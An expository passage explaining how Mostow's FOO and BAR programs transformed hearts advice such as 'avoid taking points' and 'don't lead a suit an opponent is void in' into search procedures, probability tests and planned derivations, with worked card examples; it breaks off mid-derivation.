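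Whether South can follow the rule here depends on the meaning of `low`. If a low card is one below some fixed rank, the ace doesn't qualify and no legal card satisfies the rule, so a program needs another instruction. If `low` means the lowest card that the player may legally play, the ace qualifies, and South obeys the rule but still takes the queen. Neither reading would have saved any points. No step of the derivation caused the loss in this trick, because if West meant to throw the queen, South could no longer follow even the original advice. South's last chance to get rid of the ace may have been the first trick, when the rule favoured keeping it.

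## Rewriting the same advice into a search over possible tricks

FOO's other procedure for "avoid taking points" searches through the ways the current trick could end and proposes only cards that take no points in any of them. This takes more work than following "play a low card", which is quick but can still leave the player with thirteen points. Fürnkranz and colleagues called the search procedure much more intricate than advice like "Get the Lead".

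Mostow explained the derivation in the 1983 chapter "Machine Transformation of Advice Into a Heuristic Search Procedure" in *Machine Learning*, edited by Michalski, Carbonell and Mitchell. Heuristic search means generating possible sequences of choices and using tests to discard or order them. The choices could be turns in a maze, moves in a puzzle or cards in a trick. Many problems have this form, so a program can store it once as a template and fill in the blanks for each new problem. Jones described what FOO made from "avoid taking points" as a heuristic-search problem solver.

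### Filling in the template

FOO's definition of a trick already contains a sequence of choices, `(each p1 (players) (play-card p1))`. Together with the rules of hearts, that is enough to reconstruct a first version of the search, given here in plain English rather than FOO's notation:

| Part of the template | What goes there for "avoid taking points" |
|---|---|
| Choices | The card that each player adds to the trick |
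| Order of the choices | The order of play |
| Options for each choice | The player's own legal cards, and any unseen card for an opponent still to play |
| Test on a partial sequence | Nothing yet |
| Test on a complete sequence | The player has not won a trick with points in it |
| Order in which to try the options | Any |

The advice is now the test on complete sequences, "do not win a trick that has points", a form FOO also reached while deriving the "low card" rule. To derive that rule, FOO had to remove `(trick-winner)`, but a search can keep the term because the program makes up the missing cards, so every trick it tests is complete and has a definite winner. One imagined trick doesn't show how the real one will go, so the program has to cover every way it might go.

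The search also has to allow for the fact that the player controls only one of the choices. Someone looking for a way out of a maze needs a single route that works. A hearts player picks one card and the opponents pick the rest, so a card is safe only if every completion of the trick passes the test. For a player called South, with West and North still to play, the procedure is:

```
for each legal card S in South's hand:
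    for each unseen card W that West might play:
        for each other unseen card N that North might play:
            if South wins this trick and it has points in it:
                reject S
propose every card that is left
```

### A trick with 650 endings

In a hypothetical four-player game, East leads the queen of hearts to the fifth trick. South plays second and holds the five, ten and king of hearts. The first four tricks used 16 cards, South has nine and the queen is on the table, so South hasn't seen the other 26.

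If the program ignores the rule about following suit, West could play any of the 26 cards and North any of the other 25. That makes 26 × 25 = 650 completions for each of South's hearts, or 1,950 in total. The number depends heavily on the player's position in the trick. At the same stage of the game, the leader would have 27 × 26 × 25 = 17,550 completions to consider for each card, the third player 25, and the last player one.

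The trick already contains a point, so South takes points exactly when South wins it. The queen beats both the five and the ten, so South avoids taking points in all 650 completions for each card. The king loses only to the ace. If the ace is still unseen, it appears in 50 of the king's 650 completions, and South wins the trick in the other 600. If the ace has already been played, South wins in all 650. The search therefore rejects the king and proposes the five and the ten.

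It has no preference between them, although the teacher in Ellman's example would have played the ten.

No human player would go through 1,950 tricks to find this out. The queen beats the five and the ten whatever West and North play, so South needs only one comparison for each. For the king, South only has to imagine one possible trick in which neither opponent plays the ace.

### Moving the test into the generator

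The first version wastes effort because it generates each complete trick without using the test, and only then applies the test before starting again. The obvious remedy is to move information out of the test and into the part of the program that generates candidates. Dietterich and Bennett called this "test incorporation" in *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, and cited Mostow's work as a system that improved a heuristic search in this way.

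Their own example was a program that looks for pairs of full brothers in a database of family relations. The naive version generates every combination of two children, a mother and a father, and then checks whether both children are male, whether both adults are parents of both children, and so on. In a hypothetical database of 100 people, half of them male, that means 100 million combinations. Generating only males for the first child halves the number. If the program then looks up that child's recorded parents instead of trying everyone as mother and father, at most 50 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 combinations remain. Nearly all of the reduction comes from not completing combinations that have already failed a check.

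The hearts search allows the same kind of improvement. After adding South's card to a possible trick, the program can compare it with the highest card of the suit so far. If South's card is lower, South can't win, and the program can approve the card without generating West's and North's plays. In the example, this removes 1,300 of the 1,950 completions from the search.

That comparison doesn't rule out the king, and here the order in which the program tries the options matters. Suppose it tries the ace first for West and then first for North. It goes through 25 harmless tricks in which West has the ace and one in which North has it before the 27th trick rules out the king. If it tries the ace last, the first trick rules out the king. Such a search should begin with the cards that would do South the most harm, since one bad trick is enough to end it.

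The program can also discard options. A trick in which somebody beats the king is never bad for South, so a search for bad tricks doesn't need to generate the ace.

The example is unusually easy because the queen of hearts puts a point in the trick from the start. Suppose East had led the ten of clubs instead, and South held the jack and four of clubs. The 26 unseen cards are the queen, king and ace of clubs, two clubs below the ten, seven hearts, the queen of spades and thirteen cards that score nothing. The four is safe because it loses to the ten. The jack is a bad choice if nobody beats it and at least one opponent plays a point card.

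As before, there are 650 completions. Excluding the three clubs that beat the jack leaves 23 × 22 = 506. Of these, 15 × 14 = 210 have no point card, so a generator that also excludes those produces 296 tricks. All of them are bad for South, so the program has nothing left to test. It can reject the jack without listing them, as soon as it finds one unseen point card and one other unseen card that doesn't beat the jack. Dietterich and Bennett regarded this as the ideal outcome, in which the whole test is built into the generator and the algorithm computes its answer directly.

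Checking a trick before it is finished requires a test that can be split into parts. Dietterich and Bennett illustrated the alternative with a perfect combination safe, which gives no response until someone has entered the whole combination, so a burglar can only try them all. The original goal, `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`, is rather like the safe, because a program that treated `take-points` as a single yes-or-no question about a finished trick would have nothing to check earlier. FOO's long chain of small replacements also helped the search, because unfolding `take-points` separated who wins the trick from whether it has points, and each of these questions can be partly answered while the trick is still going on.

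Some improvements need facts that the test doesn't contain. The brothers program checks whether two people share a mother and a father, but that check doesn't include the fact that nobody has more than two parents. Test incorporation alone therefore can't produce a program that stops looking for parents after finding two. In hearts, the test covers the winner and the points but not the pack. The program needs another source for the fact that West and North can't both play the ace of hearts, which reduces the number of completions from 26 × 26 to 26 × 25.

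Refining the search also makes it less flexible. A programmer could change the naive search's goal from "avoid taking points" to "get the lead" by replacing the final test with "South wins". The refined search for the jack of clubs spreads the old test through the choice of which cards to generate, so changing the goal means deriving the search again. Dietterich and Bennett made the same general point, that a program is easy to redirect only while its test remains separate.

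### Which improvements keep the answer exact

All these changes save work, but some are safer than others. Changing the order of the options is harmless if the program either finds a bad trick or reaches the end of the list. If a time limit stops the search early, a card may still be a losing one even though the program has found no bad trick for it.

Moving a test earlier is exact if nothing later can reverse its result. "The queen beats the five" stays true whatever is played next, but "the king is winning so far" becomes false if the ace appears. A program that rejected every card as soon as that card was winning a trick with points would correctly reject the king in this example, but it would wrongly reject the king if the ace was certain to be played later.

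The search stays exact if the program skips only options that couldn't change the answer. With the king, every card other than the ace has the same effect, so the program can put the 650 completions into three groups: 25 in which West plays the ace, 25 in which North does, and 600 in which neither does. It then needs to check only one trick from each group. Skipping options because they seem unlikely could change the answer. If the program assumed that West and North would always follow suit, for example, it would never consider the discard of the queen of spades that makes the jack of clubs dangerous.

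The figure of 650 is too high because it includes tricks that the rules don't allow. For example, West can't throw a diamond on the queen of hearts while holding a heart. Including these tricks may make the program reject a safe card, but it will never approve a card that could take points, because the list still contains every trick that could actually occur.

In another hypothetical deal, this does harm. With two tricks left, East leads the four of diamonds. South holds the ace and two of diamonds. The five unseen cards are the six, eight, ten and king of diamonds and the queen of spades. West and North have two cards each, and only one of the five is not a diamond, so each of them must have a diamond and play one. South can therefore play the ace without risking points in this trick.

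A search that ignores the rule about following suit generates 5 × 4 = 20 completions. The queen of spades is in eight of them, so the search rejects the ace and proposes only the two. South then has the ace left for the last trick, in which the queen is certain to appear, and takes thirteen points if the leader plays a diamond. If South plays the ace now and leads the two next, somebody else's diamond is bound to beat the two, and South takes nothing. An exact search would have proposed both cards, though it would have given no reason to prefer the ace.

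Ignoring the rule has an even larger effect on the leader. As long as there are three unseen cards outside the suit led, including a point card, the search can always construct a trick in which all three opponents discard and the leader wins points. It would therefore reject every lead, even a two. Adding the rule eliminates impossible tricks, but often leaves some in which the leader wins points, because the leader usually can't prove that an opponent has a card of the suit. The search then finds no acceptable card, and the player needs other advice, such as the "low card" rule, which is less reliable but would still yield a card to play.

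The demand for certainty also hides how large a risk is. The king of hearts fails in 600 completions out of 650, and a card that failed in only one would get the same treatment. (These are counts and not probabilities, since some of the completions are impossible and the rest are not equally likely.)

Improving a search also takes time. Dietterich and Bennett considered problem solvers that refine their own searches while they run, and saw that the refining could take longer than the search it was meant to shorten. They imagined a second program to decide which refinements were worth making, then a third to supervise the second, and so on without end. FOO avoided most of this problem by rewriting the advice once, before the game, after which the finished search could be used for any number of tricks.

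Some information arrives only during play, though. Dietterich and Bennett compared this to guessing a number and hearing whether the guess was too high or too low. A sensible player uses each answer at once to narrow the range of further guesses. Similarly, each card played in hearts is one fewer for the program to generate. A search with a place for the current list of unseen cards can use this information without further rewriting.

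### From tricks to melodies

Mostow also tried FOO's rules on a music task, composing a cantus firmus, a short melody to which students of counterpoint add other parts. The melody must follow strict rules, which typically require it to begin and end on the home note, move mostly by step and reach its highest note only once.

The search template fits this task well. The choices are the notes, in the order they sound, and the rules are the tests. A melody of ten notes, each chosen from eight pitches, would have 8¹⁰ possible versions, or a little over a billion. A program that generates them all before checking the first and last notes will reject almost all of them. Fixing those two notes in the generator leaves 8⁸ melodies, or about 17 million, without excluding any acceptable ones. The program can also apply a rule against large leaps before the melody is complete, because a forbidden leap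 between the third and fourth notes stays forbidden whatever comes after it.

The rule about the highest note is harder to move, because a melody can obey it even if its first five notes, taken alone, break it. If those notes reach G twice and go no higher, the finished melody still obeys the rule as long as the sixth note is an A and no later note equals or exceeds it. A program that rejected the first five notes would lose good melodies.

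It can avoid this by choosing the highest note in advance, generating no notes above it and requiring it to appear exactly once. A second appearance is then a permanent fault, and the early test is exact. Dietterich and Bennett noticed the same need in their family database. If the database had recorded couples and their children instead of individual parents, the program would have had to restate what "full brothers" means before it could move any of the test.

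The composer also chooses every note, so the program needs to find only one melody that passes all the tests. In hearts, a card is safe only if nothing the opponents might do leads to a bad result. A template for both tasks must therefore allow the program either to find one good sequence or to check that there are no bad ones.

The music test is stronger evidence of generality for some rules than for others. Unfolding was likely to work on melodies anyway. The more significant result is that knowledge about searching, such as when a test can be moved earlier, applies to notes as well as to cards. But both tasks consist of a short sequence of choices from a small, known set, and people had already written down the rules for both. These similarities are the ones that matter most to a search. Advice about bringing up a child or running a company offers no such list of choices, so success with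 melodies is little reason to expect that FOO's rules would have coped with it.

Mostow kept working on programs that reason about search. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Search Algorithms* (Mostow, 1989) starts from the premise that a program can learn by reasoning about a problem solver only if it has a suitable description of it. The paper presents a description of heuristic search designed for a program to draw conclusions from and transform.

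In the same year, Mostow and Prieditis, in *Discovering Admissible Search Heuristics by Abstracting and Optimizing* (1989), described ABSOLVER, a program that derived heuristics guaranteed to lead to an optimal solution. Such a guarantee normally depends on never overestimating the remaining distance to the goal. One way to get a suitable estimate is to drop some of the rules. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, a program can let the tiles pass through each other and count the moves they would need. The real puzzle can't take fewer moves than that.

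Ignoring the rule about following suit is the same type of simplification. It too can be wrong in only one direction, so the hearts search could use it without ever classifying a dangerous card as safe. Mostow and Prieditis found that simplifying a problem was not enough to make a heuristic worth using, because solving the simplified problem could still be slow. ABSOLVER therefore also had transformations that sped up the calculation, such as splitting the simplified problem into independent parts, which is possible when the tiles no longer block each other. They tested the transformations on a variety of problems and derived both known and new heuristics, which is broader evidence of generality than one card game and one kind of melody.

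## Replacing facts the player cannot see

The advice that Mostow used to introduce BAR, "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left", already concerns something the player controls. The player lacks only information about the opponents' hands.

Every word of the warning has an exact meaning. In an illustrative encoding in FOO's style, with `p` for an opponent and `s` for a suit, the definition of a void would be

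```
(void p s)  =  (not (exists c (hand p) (in-suit c s)))
```

Unfolding `void` gives "p's hand has no card of suit s". A program could check that if it had the hand, but the player can't see an opponent's cards. More unfolding won't help, because the definition of a hand doesn't include which cards are in it. The program needs a different expression that the player can evaluate and that is always, or at least usually, true when the opponent is void.

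Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase several such substitutes from Mostow's thesis. One relies on past play, another on counting the cards of a suit until none are missing, and a third gives only the number of cards of the suit that are out. The rules of hearts are enough to reconstruct how a program could reach each one, though FOO's own steps may have been different.

A hypothetical deal shows how much they differ. In a four-player game, South is about to lead to the fifth trick. The first two tricks were in clubs, the third in spades and the fourth in diamonds. Everyone followed suit except West, who threw a diamond on the second club trick.

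| Suit | Already played | In South's hand | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs | 7 | 2, including the three | 4 |
| Diamonds | 5 | 5, including the two | 3 |
| Spades | 4 | 1, the ace | 8 |
| Hearts | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The two of clubs has been played, but the queen of spades has not. Under a common rule, South can't lead a heart until somebody has discarded one, so South can lead only a club, a diamond or a spade.

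### Proof from past play

Because players must follow suit if they can, anyone who plays a different suit has none of the suit led. That establishes a void at the time of the trick, and one more step brings it up to date. Nobody picks up cards during play, so an opponent who had no clubs in the second trick has none in the fifth. The program can then replace `(void p s)` with

```
(exists t (earlier-tricks)
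  (and (= (suit-led t) s)
       (not (in-suit (card-of p t) s))))
```

In words, someone led suit s in an earlier trick and p played a different suit. The player needs to remember only which opponents have failed to follow which suits. The thesis's version of hearts has two opponents and four suits, which makes eight yes-or-no facts, and Fürnkranz and colleagues used eight. A four-player game has three opponents, so it needs twelve.

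In the example, this test identifies West's void in clubs. It can't wrongly report a void unless somebody has broken the rules, but it can miss many voids. An opponent who followed suit with their last diamond on the fourth trick looks the same as one who still has two diamonds.

The evidence also tends to come late, because opponents usually reveal a void by discarding when somebody leads the suit, which is what the warning is meant to prevent. The test can protect the next player to lead the suit, but the player who exposed the void may already have taken the queen of spades.

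### Proof from counting

The thesis's counting test checks whether every card of a suit has been played or is in the player's own hand. A program can derive this test from the fact that each card is in exactly one place. The opponents' cards are therefore the pack minus the cards played and the player's own. If none of the remaining cards are clubs, any particular opponent is void in clubs.

This requires a tally for each suit and a look at one's own hand, but no record of who played what. Like the test from past play, it never gives a false alarm if the player has counted correctly. However, it detects a void only when all the opponents are void at once. The danger is greatest then, because any card the leader plays in that suit will win. In the example it detects nothing, not even West's lack of clubs, because four clubs are still missing.

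The advice was about whether *some* opponent is void in a suit, but the test waits until all of them are. If only two cards of the suit are unseen, at least one of the three opponents must be void in it. A program that kept "some opponent" in the expression could therefore give the warning two cards earlier, with the same certainty.

Counting can also prove that no opponent is void in a suit. An opponent has no spades only if the other two hold all the unseen ones. With two tricks left, those two hold four cards between them, so if five spades are unseen, every opponent must have at least one.

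Neither of the thesis's proofs gives false alarms, so a player can use both and conclude that an opponent is void if either one shows it. Fürnkranz and colleagues combined them with a logical "or" in one of their learning players. They stored the result as true or false, so an opponent who had not been shown to be void got the same value as one who certainly had cards of the suit.

Ellman used the term "limited scope" for a theory that gives no answer in some cases. Both proofs are limited in this way. This is harmless if the program treats a missing answer as unknown, but if it takes "no proof of a void" to mean "no void", it will sometimes be wrong.

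The opposite policy, which FOO's rule for replacing a statement with "this is possible" would produce, is to assume a void unless the player can rule one out. In the "low card" derivation, the rule only made the player a little too careful, but here it would forbid every lead. Any two of South's opponents hold eighteen cards between them, enough to include all the missing cards of any suit, so the third could always be void. A transformation can therefore apply to both pieces of advice but be useful for only one.

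### Estimating the chance of a void

FOO has a rule between these extremes, which replaces a statement with "the probability of this is high". The procedure in the thesis counts how many cards of a suit have already been played, from 0 to 13. As that number rises, fewer cards of the suit remain in the players' hands, so it is more likely that someone has none.

The count must be corrected for the player's own cards. In the example, South holds five of the remaining diamonds, so the opponents have only three diamonds but four clubs. Without this correction, clubs would look more depleted, because seven clubs and only five diamonds have been played.

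We can turn the number of unseen cards into a probability by assuming that earlier play reveals nothing about the opponents' hands, so that every way of dealing the unseen cards is equally likely. At the start of the fifth trick, the players have played sixteen cards and South holds nine. That leaves 27 unseen cards, nine in each opponent's hand.

If k of the unseen cards belong to a suit, they can occupy the 27 places in C(27,k) ways, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. West is void if all k are among the eighteen places in the other two hands, which can happen in C(18,k) ways. The chance that West is void is therefore

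```
C(18,k) / C(27,k)
```

For three unseen cards this is 816 / 2,925, or about 28%. For eight it is 43,758 / 2,220,075, or about 2%.

These figures concern one named opponent, whereas the warning applies if *any* opponent is void. To get that chance, add the figures for the three opponents, then subtract the arrangements counted twice because two opponents are void. If at least one card of the suit is unseen, the result is

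```
(3 × C(18,k) − 3 × C(9,k)) / C(27,k)
```

| Unseen cards of the suit | A named opponent is void | At least one opponent is void |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 44% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 5 | 11% | 31% |
| 6 | 6% | 19% |
| 8 | 2% | 6% |

The two entries of 100% follow from the earlier proof that two cards can't supply three opponents. In the row for three cards, the difference between the columns could change South's lead. A program that checked separately whether each opponent was more likely than not to be void would calculate 28% for each and approve leading a diamond, even though the odds are three to one that at least one opponent has no diamonds.

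Unlike the proofs, an estimate can be wrong in either direction. If each opponent has exactly one diamond, a warning based on the 75% is a false alarm. If the program approves spades because the risk is only 6%, it will occasionally miss a void.

The assumption about earlier play is also false in this deal. With four clubs unseen, the formula gives a 50% chance that somebody is void in clubs, although West has already shown a void. West's void changes the estimates for the other players too. North and East must hold all four missing clubs, so the chance that North has none is C(9,4) / C(18,4), or about 4%, instead of the 17% that the original formula gives.

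West's discard of a diamond may also be informative. The thesis included advice to get rid of a suit, and a player following it might discard diamonds because they had only a few left. West would then be more likely to be void in diamonds than the formula implies. How much more likely depends on West's habits, which can't be determined by counting cards.

### How much risk to accept

The three kinds of evidence lead to different play. Under the test from past play, South may lead anything but a club. Under the counting test, South may lead any of the three suits. If South uses the simple formula and avoids suits with more than a 60% chance of a void, South may lead clubs but not diamonds, even though West certainly has no clubs.

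All three procedures are operational, since South has the information that each requires. Ellman noted that researchers usually didn't consider truth when judging how operational a theory was. This example shows why operationality alone isn't enough to choose between the procedures, a choice BAR left to a person.

The figure of 60% is arbitrary. An opponent either has "no cards left" in a suit or has some, so an adviser who phrases a warning that way has not said what to do about a chance of 6% or 75%. A limit of 5% would rule out all three suits that South may lead, while 80% would let South lead a diamond even when somebody is probably void. A program could do without a limit by always choosing the suit with the lowest risk, but that would replace a prohibition with a comparison, which the adviser may not have meant either.

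A sensible limit on the chance of a void depends on what the player stands to lose. Suppose that a player who leads a certain suit will take thirteen points if somebody is void in it and none otherwise, and that the only other lead is sure to take one point. On average, the risky lead is better if the chance of a void is below one in thirteen, or about 8%. At the start of the fifth trick, the player could therefore lead a suit with eight unseen cards but not one with six. If the other lead would take three points, the limit rises to 23% and six unseen cards are enough. The limit depends on the scoring and on the alternatives in the player's hand, which the advice doesn't mention.

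The rank of the card matters too. Of South's three suits, spades have the lowest risk of a void, but South's only spade is the ace, which is certain to win the trick. An opponent with the queen of spades will gladly play it under the ace, giving South thirteen points even if no one is void.

The two of diamonds is completely safe to lead, despite its estimated risk of 75%. At least one opponent holds some of the three missing diamonds and must play one, which will beat the two. Even the three of clubs is safe, despite West's void, because North or East must play a higher club. Better information about voids would not have led South to these cards. An opponent's void hurts the leader only if the leader wins the trick. The person who gave the warning probably had winning leads in mind, but the warning mentions only the suit.

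Leading the two of diamonds would also let South see who failed to follow suit. A player can sometimes make an opponent reveal a hidden card.

### Flushing the queen

"Flush the queen", another piece of advice in the thesis, relies on this. Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase its operational form as opening with spades as long as the queen of spades is not out. A safer version restricts the lead to spades lower than the queen.

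If the queen of spades is neither in the player's hand nor among the cards already played, an opponent has it. Like the counting test, this inference relies on every card being in exactly one place, but it produces no false alarms and misses no cases. The player still doesn't know which opponent has the queen, but flushing doesn't require that knowledge, because a spade lead forces every opponent to play a spade if they have one.

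The obstacle is an unavailable action: the player wants the queen on the table but can't play an opponent's card. The requirement to follow suit provides an indirect way to do it. One possible derivation runs backwards from the goal:

1. The holder must play the queen if she is the only card the holder may legally play.
2. When somebody leads spades, the holder may play only spades, so it is enough for the queen to be the holder's last spade.
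3. Each spade trick takes one spade from the holder.
4. The leader can start a spade trick by playing a spade.

If East has the queen and two other spades, East can play the other two on the first two spade leads, but has to play the queen on the third. South can therefore use the rule that players must follow suit to force a card out, as well as to infer a void from a discard.

The final step doesn't guarantee success. The player may run out of spades or fail to regain the lead. East may also become void in another suit and discard the queen on somebody's trick, possibly South's. The step replaces the goal of bringing the queen out, which may take several tricks and some luck, with an action that helps to achieve it, "lead a spade."

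The restriction to spades below the queen also guarantees, without relying on probability, that the leader cannot capture the queen in that trick, wherever it is and whatever anyone plays. Whoever holds the queen has a spade and must follow suit when a spade is led. If the queen is played, it therefore beats the lower spade that was led.

The guarantee covers only the queen's thirteen points. The player can still take a point by leading the ten of spades if the holder keeps the queen back, nobody else beats the ten, and an opponent with no spades throws a heart on it.

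In South's position, the plain version recommends the ace of spades, since that is South's only spade and the queen is still missing. The safer version recommends nothing, because South has no spade below the queen. The safer version is sometimes too strict. If a player leads the king, the queen and the ace may both fall on it, and whoever played the ace takes the thirteen points. But the player can't count on that, and the plain version doesn't distinguish the king from the four.

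Even the condition "the queen is not out" needs careful encoding. If it means only that nobody has played the queen, the procedure will make a player who holds it lead spades and use up the low spades that protect it. The thesis's test for this condition avoids the problem by giving the same result when the queen is in the player's own hand as when it has already been played.

Flushing the queen also conflicts with the warning about voids, because each spade lead makes it more likely that an opponent has run out of spades. With eight spades unseen at the start of the fifth trick, the chance that some opponent has none is 6%. After one more spade trick to which all three opponents follow, five spades remain among 24 unseen cards, and the same calculation gives 30%. If the queen still hasn't appeared, the advice to flush her is to lead yet another spade.

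## Choosing each step: the human guide in FOO and the planner in BAR

FOO's rules determined which replacements were legitimate, but a person chose which one to make at each step. According to Ellman, some of the resulting sequences ran to more than 100 rule applications. Mostow built BAR to make some of these choices itself, though a person still had to select among the plans it found.

### What the person did in FOO

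At each step the person named a rule and the part of the expression to apply it to, and FOO applied it. If the person chose to unfold `avoid`, for example, FOO made the substitution. The title of Mostow's thesis describes the transformation of advice as "mechanical". Each step was mechanical in the sense that a machine could carry it out without insight, but choosing the order of the steps was not.

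A rough calculation with invented figures suggests how much the person contributed. Suppose ten steps are possible at each point. Choosing one takes about 3.3 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a derivation of 100 steps takes about 330 bits. The finished "low card" rule has eleven terms. Someone who wrote it directly, picking each term from a vocabulary of 100, would supply about 73 bits. On these figures, guiding FOO to the rule takes more information than writing the rule directly.

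Even though a person chose each step, the derivation shows that general rules can get from the advice to the procedure, and where the meaning changed on the way. Typing in "play a low card" would show only that the person knew the game. But the person choosing among the rules could also know hearts well, which qualifies the claim that all of FOO's knowledge of the game was in its definitions.

### Why the derivations were long

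The length of a derivation doesn't determine whether it needs a guide. Long division can take dozens of steps, but a calculator can do it without guidance because there is only one possible next step at each point. A three-step derivation could still need a person to guide it if each step had fifty plausible alternatives.

As in the "low card" derivation, the length came mainly from general rules making small changes. Hearts concepts are also defined in terms of other hearts concepts, so unfolding one term usually exposes more. For example, unfolding `void` leaves `cards-in-hand` and `in-suit`. Unfolding `trick` produced `take-trick` and `trick-winner`, both of which FOO later had to unfold or replace.

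Other steps only simplified or rearranged the results of earlier ones. After case analysis split a trick into playing the cards and taking them, a step had to remove the playing half, in which nobody takes anything. After partial matching, another step had to move the condition about the winner out from among the conditions about cards.

Other steps were useful only as preparation for another rule. Partial matching couldn't be applied to "the winner takes the trick" and "I take points" until both were expressed in terms of somebody taking a card. The unfoldings that put them in that form didn't make the advice easier to follow.

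The expressions that Cardiff University prints are good evidence for this, because a reader can compare each with the next, but they do not show why a person was needed. A program could have done much of the simplifying after each step without asking anyone.

### Why FOO could not choose for itself

After FOO had unfolded `avoid` and `trick`, the advice was that `(take-points me)` must not happen `during` a two-stage scenario in which the players play their cards and then the winner takes the trick. Five hearts terms remained: `players`, `play-card`, `take-trick`, `trick-winner` and `take-points`. If all five have definitions, there are five terms to unfold, and case analysis on `during` is a sixth option. Two of the rules Ellman lists apply to any statement, one replacing it with "this is possible" and the other with "the probability of this is high". Applying them to the `during` statement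 brings the total to eight options from only four kinds of rule, and FOO had others.

The same rule can also lead to different advice depending on when the person uses it. FOO used the "possible" rule late in the "low card" derivation, on the statement that the trick has points, which made the player a little more careful. If the person applies it now, to the whole `during` statement, the advice becomes "make sure it is not even possible that I take points", which requires certainty, much like the test in the search procedure. Both uses are legitimate, and a program cannot determine from the rule which one the adviser would prefer.

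Many sequences differ only in order. If the five unfoldings don't interfere with each other, a person can do them in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders and reach the same expression. Some sequences never end. "This is possible" is itself a statement, so the rule, as Ellman prints it, lets a program go on to "it is possible that this is possible" and so on forever.

A program could cope with many options if it could tell when it was getting closer. Chess programs manage this fairly well by counting material. The obvious measures fail here, as a count of the terms in Cardiff's printed expressions shows (parentheses left out):

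| Stage of the derivation | Terms | Does `trick-winner` appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded advice | 4 | No |
| After unfolding `avoid` and `trick` | 13 | Yes |
| After case analysis and further unfolding | 15 | Yes |
| "Do not win a trick that has points" | 8 | Yes |
| "Low card" rule | 11 | No |

A program that preferred shorter expressions would never transform the original advice, which is the shortest of the five expressions. Counting the terms that the player can't evaluate would be no better a guide. One such term, `(trick-winner)`, isn't in the encoded advice but appears as soon as FOO unfolds `trick` and stays until the last stage, so by this measure the derivation starts by getting worse.

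FOO also needed a human guide because the same advice could have more than one acceptable result, such as its "low card" rule and its search. The evidence for this reason is firmer than the count of eight options. A chess program doesn't need a user to choose among results in this way, because its goal is always checkmate.

Dietterich and Bennett traced part of the difficulty to the word "operational". The early papers used it to cover three things: whether the player can carry out the advice, whether the player can do so efficiently, and whether the result is approximately correct. The "low card" rule is faster than the search but, unlike the search, can make mistakes about the current trick. A program that checks only whether a procedure will run cannot choose between them. Dietterich and Bennett concluded that a program that improves a problem solver needs some knowledge of the utility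 function used to judge the result. FOO's user supplied that judgement by choosing which route to take.

### How BAR found the obstacle

BAR kept the method of rewriting by general rules and added a planner. To guide its search, the planner had to identify which parts of an expression prevented it from being executed. Ellman explains that each hearts concept carried a mark for this purpose, showing whether a statement was evaluable, a function computable, an event controllable, or a constraint achievable. `point-cards` had a favourable mark because a player always knows which cards score, and `void` had an unfavourable one.

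General rules extended the marks to larger expressions. If a function is computable and the player can evaluate all its inputs, the player can evaluate the result. If the player can evaluate a constraint and controls the variable it applies to, the player can satisfy it.

The requirement `(low (card-of me))` is achievable if the hand contains a low card, because the player chooses which card to play and can see whether it is low. The requirement `(not (= (trick-winner) me))` is not achievable, because the player can't compute the winner. A planner with this information can stop considering some legitimate steps. For example, it needn't unfold `players`, one of the eight options above, because every player already knows who is at the table.

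The marks were all-or-nothing and applied to a concept in every situation. The last player in a trick can work out who will win it, but a single mark on `trick-winner` cannot represent that exception.

### Choosing rules by what they change

BAR then used means-ends analysis, which chooses steps that reduce a difference between the current state and the goal. Ellman gives an example from STRIPS, a robot planner of the early 1970s. The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have the box in room 1. Pushing the box through the door would achieve that, but the robot must first be in the room with the box. Getting to room 2 therefore becomes a new goal, which the robot can achieve by walking through the door.

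Walking to room 2 doesn't by itself bring the box any closer, and makes sense only as preparation for the push. The unfoldings before partial matching are also preparation, and means-ends analysis can justify them in a way that counting terms cannot. If partial matching would remove an obstacle but needs two events of the same kind, producing two such events becomes the next goal.

The method requires knowledge of which steps reduce which differences. Earlier planners could get it from a table that a programmer had written by hand. For hearts advice, such a table might begin like this:

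| Difference to remove | Rules to try |
|---|---|
| The player can't tell whether a statement is true | Replace it with "this is possible" or "the probability of this is high" |
| Two events use different terms | Unfold both |
| One event covers several stages | Case analysis |

A table of which rules help with which differences is hard to maintain. Whoever adds a rule has to check it against every difference, and the planner won't use the rule for any difference that person misses. Mostow designed BAR to work without such a table, by analysing the transformations themselves to find sequences that might help with a given problem, so that people could add transformations without changing the problem solver.

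The result of the "possible" rule depends only on what the player knows, which the player can check. By analysing this, a program could work out that the rule is worth trying on any statement that isn't evaluable, without anyone having to write that down separately.

This kind of analysis shows what sort of expression a rule produces, but can't establish whether the resulting advice is any good. Mostow claimed only that the sequences might help.

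### Planning with less detail

BAR also planned with simplified descriptions, in what Mostow called an abstraction space, before dealing with the full expressions. Ellman describes SOAR, a general problem-solving program, working on a sliding-tile puzzle in a similar way. SOAR first considers large operations, such as getting the blank into its final position and then the tile numbered 1, and then works out the individual moves for each operation.

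This can help, as a hypothetical twelve-step derivation shows. With ten options at each step, there are 10¹², or a trillion, possible sequences. Suppose the planner first looks for a three-stage outline, with ten options for each stage, and then fills in each stage with four detailed steps. There are 1,000 possible outlines and 10,000 ways to fill in each stage, so if the chosen outline works, the planner examines at most 1,000 + 3 × 10,000 = 31,000 possibilities.

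That is the favourable case, but an outline can leave out something that matters. For example, a plan to "replace the unknown fact with a known one" fails if no known fact serves the purpose, and the planner then has to try another outline. Even if it had to fill in all 1,000 outlines, it would examine about 30 million possibilities instead of a trillion, as long as it could work on the stages separately.

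### Planning the warning about voids

The warning against leading a suit in which some opponent is void can show how these parts fit together. The definition of `void`, its mark and the general rules about marks come from Ellman. The rest is a reconstruction of how a planner of this kind could proceed, with an encoding made up for the purpose:

```
(achieve (not (exists p (opponents)
                (void p (suit-of (card-of me))))))
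```

The player chooses the card, can see its suit and knows who the opponents are. Only `void` has an unfavourable mark. Replacing it with something evaluable would make the whole constraint achievable, so this is the planner's goal.

Several outlines would do this. The planner could:

- replace "p is void" with "it is possible that p is void"
- replace it with "p is probably void", then find a way to estimate the probability
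- find something the player can observe that proves a void, such as a failure to follow suit
- unfold `void`, then replace the opponent's hand with cards that the player can identify

Suppose the user picks the last of these. Unfolding gives

```
(not (exists c (cards-in-hand p)
       (in-suit c (suit-of (card-of me)))))
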